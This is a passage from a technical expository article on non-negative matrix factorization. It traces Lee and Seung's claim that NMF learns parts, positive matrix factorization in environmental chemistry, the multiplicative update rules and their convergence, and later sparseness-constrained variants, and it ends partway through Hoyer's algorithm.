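# Lee and Seung's non-negative matrix factorization and the claim that it learns parts

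## Factoring non-negative data before 1999

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller tables that also contain no negative numbers. People use it to compress data and to find the ingredients that make up the data, such as the topics in a collection of documents or the sources of pollution in samples of air. The method already existed before 1999, but it became widely known that year, when Daniel Lee of Bell Laboratories and Sebastian Seung of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an article about it in *Nature*. They reported that NMF, applied to photographs of faces, learns the parts of a face because it can only add its building blocks together. Mathematicians and engineers soon began to study how much of this result non-negativity can explain and what "parts" means here.

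### The factorization V ≈ WH

Take pictures of faces so crude that each has only four pixels, the upper two covering the eyes and the lower two the mouth. Write the pixel values of each picture as a column of four numbers and set the columns side by side. The resulting table is V. With three pictures it might look like this:

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}2&1&3\\2&1&3\\1&3&0\\1&3&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&3\\1&3&0\end{pmatrix}=WH$$

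Each column of W has one entry per pixel, so it can be displayed as a picture and is called a basis image. Here the first basis image is a pair of eyes and the second is a mouth. Each column of H, called an encoding, lists how much of each basis image goes into one picture. The first picture is twice the eyes image plus the mouth image, and the third uses only the eyes image. The user chooses the number of basis images, r, which is called the rank. Real data do not factor this neatly, so the factorization is approximate, V ≈ WH, where V holds m pictures of n pixels each, W is n × r and H is r × m.

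If r equalled the number of pixels, the factorization would not need to find any structure, because each basis image could be a single lit pixel and the encodings would copy the data. With a hundred four-pixel pictures and r = 2, V holds 400 numbers and the two factors together hold 208. The same two basis images must represent all hundred pictures, which works only if the pictures have something in common. In this case, the two eye pixels always rise and fall together. In their 2000 conference paper, *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Lee and Seung make the general point that a few basis vectors can approximate many data vectors well only if the basis vectors capture structure latent in the data.

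That argument does not depend on signs, so it also applies to two older methods that use the same factorization under different constraints. One of them, vector quantization (VQ), requires each encoding to contain a single one and zeros elsewhere, so each picture is represented by just one basis image, called a prototype. With r = 2, the three pictures above would have to share two prototypes, and at least one picture would be reconstructed incorrectly.

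Principal components analysis (PCA) lets every encoding use all the basis images and lets the numbers take either sign. It requires the basis images to be perpendicular to one another and to capture as much of the data as possible. Applied to V as it stands, PCA also reproduces the three pictures exactly with r = 2, but its first basis image covers the whole face, and the second, which has to be perpendicular to the first, is positive at the mouth and negative at the eyes. To draw the third picture, which has no mouth, PCA adds some of the whole-face image and subtracts enough of the second image to remove the mouth. NMF lies between the two methods. It can combine several basis images in one picture, as PCA does, but it can only add them, so no basis image can remove what another has added.

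### Two measures of error

To fit W and H to data one needs a number that says how far WH is from V. Lee and Seung consider two. The first is the squared error, the sum over all entries of the squared differences:

$$\|V-WH\|^2=\sum_{ij}\bigl(V_{ij}-(WH)_{ij}\bigr)^2$$

The second is a generalized form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another:

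$$D(V\|WH)=\sum_{ij}\Bigl(V_{ij}\log\frac{V_{ij}}{(WH)_{ij}}-V_{ij}+(WH)_{ij}\Bigr)$$

The second measure becomes the ordinary divergence when the entries of each table sum to one. Both measures are zero when WH equals V and positive otherwise, but the second is not strictly a distance, since swapping V and WH changes its value.

The squared error and the divergence penalize mistakes differently. Suppose the model gives 1 where the data have 2, and 101 where the data have 102. The squared error is 1 in both cases, but the divergence is about 0.39 in the first and 0.005 in the second, because it penalizes the same error less on a large count. This difference has a statistical explanation. In *Non-negative matrix factorization*, Brie, Gillis and Moussaoui derive the squared error from the assumption that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong throughout the data, and the divergence from the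 assumption that the data are Poisson counts, whose scatter grows with their size.

Both measures are hard to minimize because they are not convex when W and H vary together. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, and any local minimum of such a function is also a global one. Both measures are convex in W when H is fixed, and in H when W is fixed, but not in both at once. For example, suppose V is a table with a single entry, 1. Then W = 2 with H = ½ fits perfectly, and so does W = ½ with H = 2. Halfway between these solutions, W and H are both 1.25 and their product is about 1.56, so the error is greater than zero and the graph rises above the line between the two solutions.

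Lee and Seung therefore think it unrealistic to expect an algorithm to find the global minimum, and settle for local minima, where no small change to W and H reduces the error. The starting values can affect which local minimum a computation reaches. Because the error is convex in each factor separately, one can still alternate between solving for W with H fixed and solving for H with W fixed, and the error never rises.

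### Positive matrix factorization

Chemists had long worked on a version of the problem, which they called "self-modeling curve resolution", with continuous curves in place of the basis images. Brie and colleagues doubt that anyone can trace who first wrote down the non-negative model, since it arises naturally in so many situations. They mention Imbrie and Van Andel's analysis of mineral data in the 1960s, and work in linear algebra on when an exact non-negative factorization exists and when it is unique. They credit the approximate form now in use to two Finnish researchers, Pentti Paatero and Unto Tapper, and its popularity to Lee and Seung.

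Paatero and Tapper (1994), in *Positive matrix factorization*, presented the method, PMF for short, as a new variant of factor analysis, the family of statistical techniques that explain many measured variables by a few hidden ones. Their model is

$$X=GF+E$$

where X holds the data, G and F are the two unknown factors, and E holds the residuals, the part of the data that the factors leave unexplained. All elements of G and F must be zero or more. Studies of the atmosphere usually give X one row per sample, where V has one column per image, so to pass from one notation to the other one turns the tables on their sides: the rows of F correspond to the basis images and the rows of G to the encodings.

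What PMF has and Lee and Seung's method lacks is a second table of input, σ, with the known standard deviation of every single measurement. The factors are those that minimize

$$Q=\sum_{ij}\left(\frac{e_{ij}}{\sigma_{ij}}\right)^2$$

A residual of 2 adds 4 to this sum if the measurement has a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.04 if the standard deviation is 10. If all the σ's were equal, Q would be a constant multiple of the plain squared error.

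The measurements Paatero and Tapper had in mind required both features. Philip Hopke, who studies air pollution, explains the physical side in *A Guide to Positive Matrix Factorization*, starting from the conservation of mass. The amount of lead in an air sample is the sum, over all sources, of the mass each source contributed times the share of lead in that mass. A source cannot emit negative mass or contain a negative percentage of an element. Hopke imagines measuring lead, bromine and chromium in air samples taken near a steel mill and a highway whose cars burn leaded petrol. Three elements vary, but there are only two sources, and this is visible in the data because lead and bromine rise and fall together, much like the two eye pixels above.

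The weighting accounts for the error estimates in environmental data, which vary widely from one value to the next. Some concentrations lie below what the instrument can detect, and others are missing. Hopke describes one scheme that replaces a missing value with an average and assigns it an error of four times that average, so that it barely influences the fit. Weighting also keeps the choice of units from affecting the fit. Paatero (1997) points out in *A weighted non-negative least squares algorithm for three-way 'PARAFAC' factor analysis* that an unweighted fit changes if the trace elements are expressed in parts per million instead of percent. In a weighted fit, the residual and its standard deviation change by the same factor, so the units cancel.

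Ordinary factor analysis, at the time, meant PCA followed by a "rotation", a step in which the analyst replaces G by GT and F by T⁻¹F for some invertible matrix T. The product stays the same, and with luck the new factors look more like real sources. Paatero and Tapper found that PMF's solutions usually differ from anything this procedure can produce. Often no rotation gets rid of all the negative entries. PMF also usually fitted the data better, which sounds odd for the method with more constraints, given that no factorization of the same rank has a smaller unweighted squared error than PCA's. The gain has to come from the weights. According to Hopke, scaling each data point by its own uncertainty gives a table that conventional factor analysis cannot reproduce. (Non-negativity narrows the choice among rotations; it does not in general leave only one.)

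In a companion paper, *Analysis of daily precipitation data by positive matrix factorization*, Juntto and Paatero (1994) analysed the ions in daily rain and snow from four Finnish monitoring stations. They obtained the standard deviations of the data by taking double samples at one station for a year. They tried between one and eight factors and used Q and the shape of the residuals to choose among them. The strongest factor consisted mainly of sodium, chloride and magnesium, and they took it to be sea salt, which can be checked against the known composition of sea water. The factor's ratio of chloride to sodium was close to that of sea water at the coastal stations and lower at the inland ones. For most ions the factors explained more than 90 per cent of the weighted variation; the share was lowest for potassium, at about 60 per cent in the poorest case, possibly because of contamination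 in the laboratory. In a larger study, *Source identification of bulk wet deposition in Finland by positive matrix factorization*, Järvinen, Anttila and colleagues (1995) fitted four factors to 18 years of monthly data from each of 15 stations. At one station they detected the neutralizing effect of the Estonian oil-shale industry on the acidity of the rain.

All this work assumes non-negativity because concentrations cannot be negative. Paatero explains that the physical sciences often require non-negative factors so that they correspond directly to measurable quantities, but in the same paper he lets the user drop the constraint for any variable that may need to go below zero. That option suggests he did not hold a theory that non-negativity itself finds the parts of things. The building blocks were emission sources and sea spray, which exist independently of the factorization, and the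 analyst could compare the computed factors with what chemists knew about them.

### Conic coding of handwritten digits

Lee and Seung came to the factorization from machine learning. Their first paper on it, for the 1996 NIPS conference on neural computation, cites no work by Paatero or Tapper. Their 1999 article in *Nature* cites Paatero's 1997 paper "Least squares formulation of robust non-negative factor analysis", but only where it mentions that one can also fit the factors by squared error. The article does not cite the 1994 paper that introduced PMF.

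Lee and Seung's conference paper, *Unsupervised Learning by Convex and Conic Coding*, compared four ways of building an image from basis images. Two were VQ and a close equivalent of PCA. The other two, convex coding and conic coding, were new, and both required the amounts of the basis images to be non-negative. Convex coding also required the amounts to sum to one, while conic coding set no upper limit on them. In both, the basis images had pixel values between 0 and 1. That upper limit on pixel values doesn't reduce what conic coding can represent, because a basis image can be dimmed and used in a larger amount, so conic coding is equivalent to NMF with the squared error.

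The data were handwritten digits from American zip codes, 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing, each scaled to 16 × 16 pixels. Lee and Seung learned a separate set of 25 basis images for each of the ten digits. For the digit 2, VQ gave blurry 2s, and the PCA-like method gave images with no obvious interpretation. Convex coding gave sharper 2s. Conic coding gave pieces of 2s, which Lee and Seung called "correlated strokes".

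This is an early form of the *Nature* article's idea, but the comparison with convex coding shows that non-negativity does not always produce parts. Convex coding also forbids negative numbers in both factors, yet it found whole digits. The likely reason is that its amounts must add up to one. Combining two strokes equally then leaves each at half strength, so only basis images that are complete digits can reproduce a digit at full brightness. The encodings that gave strokes had no such constraint and could add basis images together at full strength.

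The strokes also depended on r, the number of basis images. As Lee and Seung raised r, the features shrank until they were single pixels. This is the trivial solution from the four-pixel example, and it satisfies every non-negativity constraint. The user's choice of r therefore determined the size of a "part" in this experiment.

The strokes did not improve recognition either. Lee and Seung classified each test image by which digit's basis images reconstructed it with the least error. With 25 basis images per digit, conic coding misclassified 138 of the 2,007 test images, compared with 113 for convex coding and 111 for PCA. Convex coding improved to 89 errors with 100 basis images, while conic coding got worse with more than 50. They concluded that conic coding does not by itself yield good models, because it does not restrict which amounts of the basis images can occur together. The strokes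 learned from 9s could reconstruct some 7s almost perfectly, using combinations of amounts that differed from those for actual 9s.

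## The 1999 experiments and the update rules

For the *Nature* article, Lee and Seung replaced the digits with photographs of faces and compared NMF only with PCA and VQ. They left out convex coding and any test of recognition. As evidence, they printed the basis images and a similar display for text.

### Faces

The data were 2,429 frontal views of faces, hand-aligned on a grid of 19 × 19 pixels, so V had 361 rows and 2,429 columns. Lee and Seung scaled the intensities of each image to have a mean and standard deviation of 0.25, and clipped them to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping set every pixel more than one standard deviation below its image's mean to exactly zero, which may matter for whether the factors are unique. They chose r = 49 and started from random W and H. Together, W and H hold 136,710 numbers, about 16 per cent of the 876,869 in V. The published results come from 500 rounds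 of updates, which took a few hours on a Pentium II, although the fit had mostly settled before the fiftieth round.

VQ produced 49 prototypes, each a whole face. PCA produced "eigenfaces", some of which resemble distorted whole faces and many of which have no obvious visual meaning. The NMF basis images were blank over large areas, and the rest looked like a mouth, a nose or some other part of a face, with several versions of the same part in different places or shapes. To reconstruct a face, VQ used a single basis image, PCA used all of them, and NMF used only some. Gillis (2014) reproduced this NMF result in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, factorizing the same images at the same rank and finding eyes, noses, moustaches and lips.

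### Encyclopedia articles

In the second experiment, V held word counts from the Grolier encyclopedia, with one column for each of 30,991 articles and one row for each of 15,276 words. Lee and Seung chose the most frequent words after removing the 430 most common, such as "the" and "and". They set r to 200 and ran 50 rounds of updates. Each column of W is a list of word frequencies, which they call a semantic feature, and they show its eight most frequent words. One feature contains "court", "supreme", "rights" and "justice", another "president", "senate" and "congress", a third "flowers", "leaves" and "perennial", and a fourth "disease", "symptoms" and "infection".

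Their example is the entry "Constitution of the United States", in which "president" occurs 148 times and "congress" 124 times. NMF approximated the entry's word counts by giving high weight to the court and president features and none to the flowers or disease features. VQ would have had to assign the entry to a single topic. PCA would have used all 200 features, some in negative amounts, and a negative amount of a topic such as botany is hard to interpret.

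The word "lead" ranks high in two features, one with "metal", "copper" and "steel", and the other with "person", "rules" and "law". Lee and Seung conclude that NMF can use context to tell two meanings of a word apart. The first feature is clearly about metals, but the topic of the second is hard to name because its top words also include "example", "time" and "people". The article shows six of the 200 features, too few to judge how clear the rest are.

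### From no subtraction to parts

Lee and Seung attribute the face result to the absence of subtraction. PCA's basis images can cancel one another, so no single eigenface has to look like anything recognizable. In NMF, every face that uses a basis image containing a moustache gets some of the moustache. Gillis adds that, because r is small, each basis image should contain only features that many faces share. Lee and Seung describe the same idea as "coactivation". The pixels of a mouth brighten and darken together, and a basis image with no negative entries can only record which pixels vary together.

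This makes local parts plausible, but it does not prove that they must appear. Lee and Seung nevertheless state in their abstract that the constraints "lead to a parts-based representation" because they allow only additive combinations. Later in the article they more cautiously call the constraints "compatible with the intuitive notion of combining parts to form a whole". Their own comparison shows that non-negativity alone is not enough to produce parts. VQ's prototypes are averages of faces, so they have no negative pixels, and its encodings consist of zeros and a single one. VQ therefore satisfies every non-negativity constraint, yet it found whole faces. Non-negativity distinguishes NMF from PCA but not from VQ, which differs from NMF in that it cannot combine several basis images.

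Lee and Seung also contrast NMF with independent components analysis (ICA), a variant of PCA that looks for statistically independent hidden variables, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. When ICA makes the encodings of faces independent, the basis images are holistic. Lee and Seung think independence is the wrong assumption for parts, because parts tend to occur together. A face with a left eye, for example, nearly always has a right one. ICA can instead make the basis images independent. The resulting images do not cover the whole face, but representing any face takes all of them, in cancelling combinations. So a method that subtracts can also find fairly local basis images. According to Lee and Seung, NMF makes the encodings sparse as well, and they consider sparseness in both the basis images and the encodings crucial for a representation by parts.

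Lee and Seung also suggest that two constraints on neurons and synapses may help the brain develop representations by parts. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, and a synapse does not switch between excitation and inhibition. They did not test this on neural data. The proposal also involves some subtraction, because a network that computes the encoding from the image requires inhibitory feedback, even though the encodings themselves are never negative.

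### Three meanings of "parts"

The word "parts" can stand for three different claims in this argument, and the evidence for them is very unequal.

The weakest claim is that the representation is additive, meaning that each face is a sum of basis images with nothing subtracted. The non-negativity constraints guarantee this for any set of faces, and it would be true even if the 49 basis images were whole faces rather than parts.

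A stronger claim is that the basis images are local, each non-zero only in a small region such as the mouth. This claim made the article striking, and it has to be tested empirically. Lee and Seung's evidence is one montage of 49 basis images from one set of faces, which they judged by eye. They did not report a measure of locality or count how many of the 49 pass as parts. The faces were aligned by hand, so mouths fell on roughly the same pixels in every picture. Other researchers soon ran NMF on other face sets and did not always get parts. For text, locality has no literal meaning, because words in a vocabulary have no neighbours. The nearest equivalent is a feature with most of its weight on a few related words.

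The strongest claim is that the basis images are the true components from which the data were generated. Juntto and Paatero could compare their sea-salt factor with sea water, but nobody has a list of the true components of a photograph of a face, so the 1999 experiments could not have tested this claim. Such a list probably does not exist, since a camera does not make a photograph by adding a picture of a nose to a picture of a mouth.

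Lee and Seung write that NMF's success on faces and topics does not imply that it can learn parts from any database. They expect objects seen from very different viewpoints, and highly articulated objects, to need models with several levels of hidden variables, whereas NMF has one. Non-negativity might help such models, but they do not claim that it is sufficient. NMF also does not learn how parts relate to one another, for example that a mouth belongs below a nose. These caveats take up one paragraph of the article, while its title refers to "the parts of objects" without qualification.

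### The multiplicative updates

In both experiments, Lee and Seung minimized the divergence. They reported similar face results with the squared error, but their rules for it then contained a learning rate, a number that sets the size of each step, which they had to find by trial and error. In their conference paper the following year, they removed the need for this tuning and proved that the error never rises under either measure.

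For the squared error the rules are

$$H_{aj}\leftarrow H_{aj}\frac{(W^{T}V)_{aj}}{(W^{T}WH)_{aj}},\qquad W_{ia}\leftarrow W_{ia}\frac{(VH^{T})_{ia}}{(WHH^{T})_{ia}}$$

and for the divergence

$$H_{aj}\leftarrow H_{aj}\frac{\sum_i W_{ia}V_{ij}/(WH)_{ij}}{\sum_i W_{ia}},\qquad W_{ia}\leftarrow W_{ia}\frac{\sum_j H_{aj}V_{ij}/(WH)_{ij}}{\sum_j H_{aj}}$$

Here i runs over pixels, j over pictures and a over basis images, and the superscript T means that a table's rows and columns are swapped. The computation alternates between updating H and updating W. Each rule multiplies an old entry by a ratio of non-negative numbers, so no entry can become negative. If WH already equals V, every ratio is 1 and no entry changes.

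The update can be followed for one picture v and its encoding h, with W fixed. (Wᵀv)ₐ measures how strongly basis image a overlaps with the picture, and (WᵀWh)ₐ measures how strongly it overlaps with the current reconstruction Wh. When the reconstruction is too dim where basis image a is bright, the ratio of the first overlap to the second exceeds 1 and hₐ grows. The divergence rule instead averages the pixel-by-pixel ratios of picture to reconstruction, weighted by the basis image.

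For example, let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad h=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The reconstruction Wh is (1, 2, 1), which differs from v by (0, 1, 1), so the squared error is 2. The overlaps are 4 and 5 with the picture, and 3 and 3 with the reconstruction, so one update gives h = (4/3, 5/3). The new reconstruction is (4/3, 3, 5/3), and the squared error falls to 2/9. The exact solution is h = (1, 2), so the update moved the first entry away from its correct value even though it reduced the error. A second update brings the error to about 0.10.

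From the same start, the divergence rule gives h = (5/4, 7/4) and the reconstruction (1.25, 3, 1.75), whose entries add up to 6, as those of v do. Hien and Gillis (2020), in *Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that after H is updated by this rule, each column of the reconstruction always has the same total as the corresponding column of V.

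The rules had forerunners, some of which Lee and Seung cite. William Richardson in 1972 and Leon Lucy in 1974 used the divergence rule to sharpen blurred images, and Shepp and Vardi used it in 1982 for emission tomography, a kind of medical scan. In those problems W describes how the instrument blurs or projects, so it is known and only H has to be found. Lee and Seung applied the rule to both factors in turn. According to Gillis, the squared-error rule also had a precursor in work on least squares with non-negative unknowns.

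### Why the error never rises

The squared-error rule is a form of gradient descent, which moves each unknown against the slope of the error. Take half the squared error, F(h) = ½‖v − Wh‖². Its slope with respect to hₐ is (WᵀWh)ₐ − (Wᵀv)ₐ, so gradient descent with a step size ηₐ gives

$$h_a\leftarrow h_a-\eta_a\bigl[(W^{T}Wh)_a-(W^{T}v)_a\bigr]$$

Now choose

$$\eta_a=\frac{h_a}{(W^{T}Wh)_a}$$

The first term in the bracket then contributes −hₐ, which cancels the hₐ in front and leaves hₐ(Wᵀv)ₐ/(WᵀWh)ₐ, the multiplicative rule. The result cannot fall below zero because the only negative term is gone. Gradient descent is normally safe only with small steps, and these are not small, so Lee and Seung needed a separate argument to show that the steps never overshoot far enough to increase the error.

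Their argument replaces F with a simpler function that lies above it. Let hᵗ be the current encoding. An auxiliary function G(h, hᵗ) is one that is never smaller than F(h) and that equals F at h = hᵗ. If the next encoding hᵗ⁺¹ is the point where G is smallest, then

$$F(h^{t+1})\le G(h^{t+1},h^{t})\le G(h^{t},h^{t})=F(h^{t})$$

The first inequality holds because G lies above F, and the second because hᵗ⁺¹ minimizes G.

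It remains to find a G whose minimum is the multiplicative rule. Write d = h − hᵗ for the move. Because F is quadratic, it equals

$$F(h)=F(h^{t})+d^{T}\nabla F(h^{t})+\tfrac12\,d^{T}W^{T}W\,d$$

where ∇F is the list of slopes. Lee and Seung's G is the same expression with WᵀW replaced by a table K that is zero except on its diagonal, where Kₐₐ = (WᵀWhᵗ)ₐ/hₐᵗ. With this K the amounts no longer interact, so one can minimize G for each hₐ separately. The answer is to subtract the slope divided by Kₐₐ, and 1/Kₐₐ is exactly the step size ηₐ.

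To see that G lies above F, subtract one from the other:

$$G-F=\tfrac14\sum_{a,b}(W^{T}W)_{ab}\,h^{t}_a h^{t}_b\left(\frac{d_a}{h^{t}_a}-\frac{d_b}{h^{t}_b}\right)^{2}$$

Every factor is a square or a product of non-negative numbers, so the difference cannot be negative. The proof needs non-negativity because the sum could fall below zero if WᵀW had negative entries. In the example, F starts at 1, the minimum value of G is 1/6, and F at that point is 1/9, so the chain of inequalities is 1/9 ≤ 1/6 ≤ 1. The proof for the other factor is the same with W and H exchanged. Cho (2025), in *Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, fills in the algebra and suspects that Lee and Seung found the update rules first and then designed G to produce them.

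For the divergence the difficulty is a logarithm of a sum, log Σₐ Wᵢₐhₐ, in which all the amounts are tangled together. Lee and Seung split pixel i of the current reconstruction into the shares αₐ that the basis images contribute to it. Because the logarithm is concave,

$$-\log\sum_a W_{ia}h_a\le-\sum_a\alpha_a\log\frac{W_{ia}h_a}{\alpha_a},\qquad \alpha_a=\frac{W_{ia}h^{t}_a}{\sum_b W_{ib}h^{t}_b}$$

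Each amount appears in its own term on the right-hand side. Adding the remaining terms and setting the slope to zero gives the divergence rule.

### Whether the updates reach a stationary point

Lee and Seung's proof does not establish their conclusion that repeated updates are "guaranteed to converge to a locally optimal matrix factorization". The error can fall at every step without approaching a local minimum. For example, an error that runs 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on never drops below 1, even if a lower error is possible.

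A local minimum must be a stationary point, which for NMF means that the slope of the error is zero for every positive entry of W or H. For every zero entry, the slope is not negative, so raising the entry slightly would not reduce the error. Gillis considers these conditions a more formal reason why NMF tends to produce zeros. But the conditions do not determine where the zeros fall, and a basis image with zeros scattered across the face would satisfy them as well as one showing only a mouth.

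The multiplicative rules can get stuck when an entry is zero, because multiplication cannot change it. If the example starts from h = (1, 0) instead, one update gives h = (2, 0), and with W fixed all further updates leave it there, with a squared error of 6. The slope for the second entry is −3, so raising that entry would reduce the error. The updates have therefore stopped at a point that is not stationary, although Lee and Seung's theorem states that they stop only at stationary points.

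If all entries start positive, they stay positive at every finite step, provided V has no row or column of zeros, as Lin notes in *On the Convergence of Multiplicative Update Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2007). In exact arithmetic, the blank areas of the 1999 basis images are therefore values shrinking towards zero, and only rounding makes them exactly zero. But an entry can still approach zero in the limit, and the proof does not show that the slope there has the right sign. A denominator may also vanish in the limit, which leaves the rule undefined. Gonzales and Zhang had already reported numerical runs that failed to approach a stationary point. Lin thought rounding errors might be the cause and regarded the question as open.

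Lin's remedy changes the step size so that an entry can leave zero. Where an entry is smaller than a tiny number σ and its slope is negative, the step size uses σ in place of the entry. A second tiny number, δ, keeps the denominator positive. Lin proved that with these changes the computation has at least one limit point and that every limit point is stationary. On the same 2,429 faces, with r = 49 and both numbers set to 10⁻⁸, the modified rules were a little slower. After 50 seconds, half the squared error averaged 917.86, compared with 907.10 for the original rules.

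The divergence rules have a similar history. Lin credits Finesso and Spreij with a convergence analysis based on rewritten factors, but Hien and Gillis cite an example in which the original rules may converge to a point that fails the conditions. They recommend keeping every entry at or above a tiny ε, which makes every limit point a stationary point of the slightly altered problem. In *A Unified Convergence Analysis of the Multiplicative Update Algorithm*, Zhao and Tan (2016) object that such a bound forbids zeros, which are useful in many applications. They instead add a small penalty on the sum of all entries to the error, and prove convergence to the set of stationary points for a wide range of error measures. The penalty adds a small constant to the denominator, as programmers had long done to avoid dividing by zero. *Co-clustering of Response and Covariate Variables* (2026) still uses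 Lee and Seung's rule with this safeguard.

For the squared error, the update rules now have little advantage except simplicity. Gillis compared four algorithms on the 1999 faces and found that the multiplicative updates were slow. The best results came from a method that solves for one column of W at a time and sets negative values to zero. The rules remain much more competitive for the divergence. Lesens, Cohen and Uçar (2026), in *An Efficient Newton Algorithm for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with the Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, still count them as the state of the art on many datasets. They also prove that no auxiliary function that treats the amounts separately can be a tighter upper bound on the divergence than Lee and Seung's. Their own algorithm therefore lets the amounts interact. It is competitive, but each step takes more computation.

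## Faces without parts, and constraints on sparseness, 2001 to 2004

Two years after the *Nature* article, Li, Hou and colleagues (2001), in *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation*, ran NMF on another collection of faces and got holistic basis images rather than parts. The ORL database, from the Olivetti Research Laboratory in Cambridge, holds ten photographs of each of 40 people, at 112 × 92 pixels. The heads are upright and face the camera, but some turn slightly, and the lighting and expressions vary. Li and colleagues trained on half of the images, with r between 25 and 121. NMF was also less accurate than PCA at recognizing people, as conic coding had been with handwritten digits.

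### Alignment and other explanations

Li and colleagues credited the 1999 result to careful alignment of the photographs. This explanation is plausible. When heads shift and turn, a pixel that shows a lip in one photograph may show a cheek in the next, so the pixels of a mouth no longer brighten and darken together.

The data differed from those of 1999 in more than alignment. An ORL image has 10,304 pixels, against 361 in Lee and Seung's faces, and there were 200 training images instead of 2,429. The preprocessing differed too. Lee and Seung's clipping had set the darkest pixels to exactly zero. These zeros in V are a strong constraint because NMF cannot subtract, so it can reproduce a zero exactly only if every basis image used in that picture is also zero at that pixel.

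The small number of photographs may also matter. If r equals the number of photographs, the basis images can be the photographs themselves, which gives a perfect fit and whole faces. The ORL experiment, with 121 basis images for 200 photographs, was much closer to this trivial solution than the 1999 experiment, which had 49 for 2,429.

Resolution seems the least likely cause. *ORL Images*, an example in the documentation of the Nimfa software library, factorizes all 400 ORL photographs with r = 25, at full size and at half the height and width, and neither run gave local basis images. *Randomized Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) reports parts from 2,410 faces with 32,256 pixels each. Those faces were cropped and aligned, and about as numerous as the 1999 faces, so we cannot separate the effect of alignment from that of the number of images. One could test the two separately by shifting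 the 1999 faces out of alignment, or by training on only 200 of them.

### Local NMF

Li and colleagues' remedy, local NMF, adds three terms to the divergence:

$$D(V\|WH)+\alpha\sum_{a}(W^{T}W)_{aa}+\alpha\sum_{a\neq b}(W^{T}W)_{ab}-\beta\sum_a(HH^{T})_{aa}$$

Here α and β are positive weights, and the pixels of each basis image sum to one. The α term with a single index adds up the squared pixel values of each basis image. It is smallest when the brightness is spread evenly. For example, (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) scores ¼, while (½, ½, 0, 0) scores ½. The term is meant to discourage splitting one component into several smaller ones, but on its own it works against local basis images.

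The α term with a ≠ b measures how much different basis images overlap. Two images with no negative pixels have zero overlap only if no pixel is lit in both. If 49 basis images share no pixels, each covers on average at most a forty-ninth of the picture, so this is the term that makes them small. The β term rewards large values in the encodings, so the method keeps basis images that account for much of the data.

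Local NMF did produce local features from the ORL faces, but it makes the strong assumption that components overlap little. Spratling (2006), in *Learning Image Components for Object Recognition*, tested it on artificial 8 × 8 images made from 16 horizontal and vertical bars, each present with a probability of one in eight. Local NMF failed on this test and on every variation of it. Spratling attributes the failure to the method's penalty on overlap, since a horizontal and a vertical bar share a pixel. Faces have the same problem, since glasses cover part of the eye region and a moustache can reach the lips.

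### Non-negative sparse coding

Patrik Hoyer, in Helsinki, thought that learning parts required sparseness as well as non-negativity. Hoyer's *Non-negative sparse coding*, published in 2002, puts a price on the encodings:

$$\tfrac12\|V-WH\|^2+\lambda\sum_{aj}H_{aj}$$

The user chooses λ, and a larger value increases the penalty for using any basis image. The squares of each basis image's pixel values must sum to one. Otherwise, brightening all the basis images and reducing all the amounts to match would shrink the penalty towards zero while leaving WH unchanged. The update for H is Lee and Seung's multiplicative rule with λ added to the denominator.

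Hoyer tried the method on data whose true components were known. The pictures had 3 × 3 pixels and were sums of ten features: six single bars and four double bars, each made of two neighbouring single bars. Non-negative sparse coding with r = 10 found all ten. Plain NMF found the single bars with r = 6, but did not find all of them with r = 10.

Plain NMF gains nothing from a double bar because six single bars already reproduce every picture exactly. The penalty favors the double bar. Under the scaling rule, one unit of a double bar adds λ to the penalty, while the same picture made from two single bars needs about 0.71 of each and adds 1.41λ. All the data in this experiment were additive and non-negative, but a perfect fit still did not reveal the components.

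### Hoyer's measure of sparseness

The difficulty with λ is that the user can only find out by trial and error how sparse a given value makes the result. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Sparseness Constraints*, replaced the penalty with a target that the user states directly. For a vector x with n entries, let L₁ be the sum of their absolute values and L₂ the square root of the sum of their squares. Then

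$$\text{sparseness}(x)=\frac{\sqrt n-L_1/L_2}{\sqrt n-1}$$

For a vector with four entries, √n is 2, so the denominator is 1. For (1, 0, 0, 0), L₁ and L₂ are both 1, so the sparseness is 1. For (1, 1, 1, 1), L₁ is 4 and L₂ is 2, so the sparseness is 0. For (3, 1, 0, 0), L₁ is 4 and L₂ is √10, so the sparseness is about 0.74.

Multiplying a vector by a constant does not change its sparseness. The measure also does not count zeros. The vector (10, 1, 1, 1) has none, but its sparseness is about 0.72, higher than the 0.59 of (2, 2, 0, 0). *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses the measure but concedes that it arguably captures skewness instead of sparsity. According to *DeepHoyer* (2019), a survey by Hurley and Rickard found that the measure meets five of six desirable criteria for such measures.

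If k of an image's n pixels are equally bright and the rest are black, L₁/L₂ is √k. On the 361-pixel face images of 1999, a sparseness of 0.8 corresponds to about 21 lit pixels and a sparseness of 0.2 to about 237. The formula does not depend on where the lit pixels are, so 21 pixels scattered over the face score the same as 21 pixels forming a mouth.

### Constraining W or H

The user can fix the sparseness of every column of W, every row of H, both or neither. A sparse column of W is a basis image that affects few pixels. A row of H lists how much of one basis image goes into each picture, so if the row is sparse, few pictures use that basis image.

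Hoyer thinks the choice between these options depends entirely on the application. His example is a doctor with a table of symptoms, one column per patient. Most diseases are rare, so the rows of H should be sparse, but a disease may cause many symptoms, so W should be left unconstrained. For pictures of objects, it might make sense to constrain both if each object appears in few pictures and takes up a small part of each. Swapping the table's rows and columns also swaps the roles of W and H, so the choice can't be made on mathematical grounds.

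### The algorithm and its projection step

The computation starts from random positive W and H and adjusts them to the required sparseness. It then alternates between the two factors. If W has a constraint, the algorithm takes a small gradient step,

$$W\leftarrow W-\mu_W(WH-V)H^{T}$$

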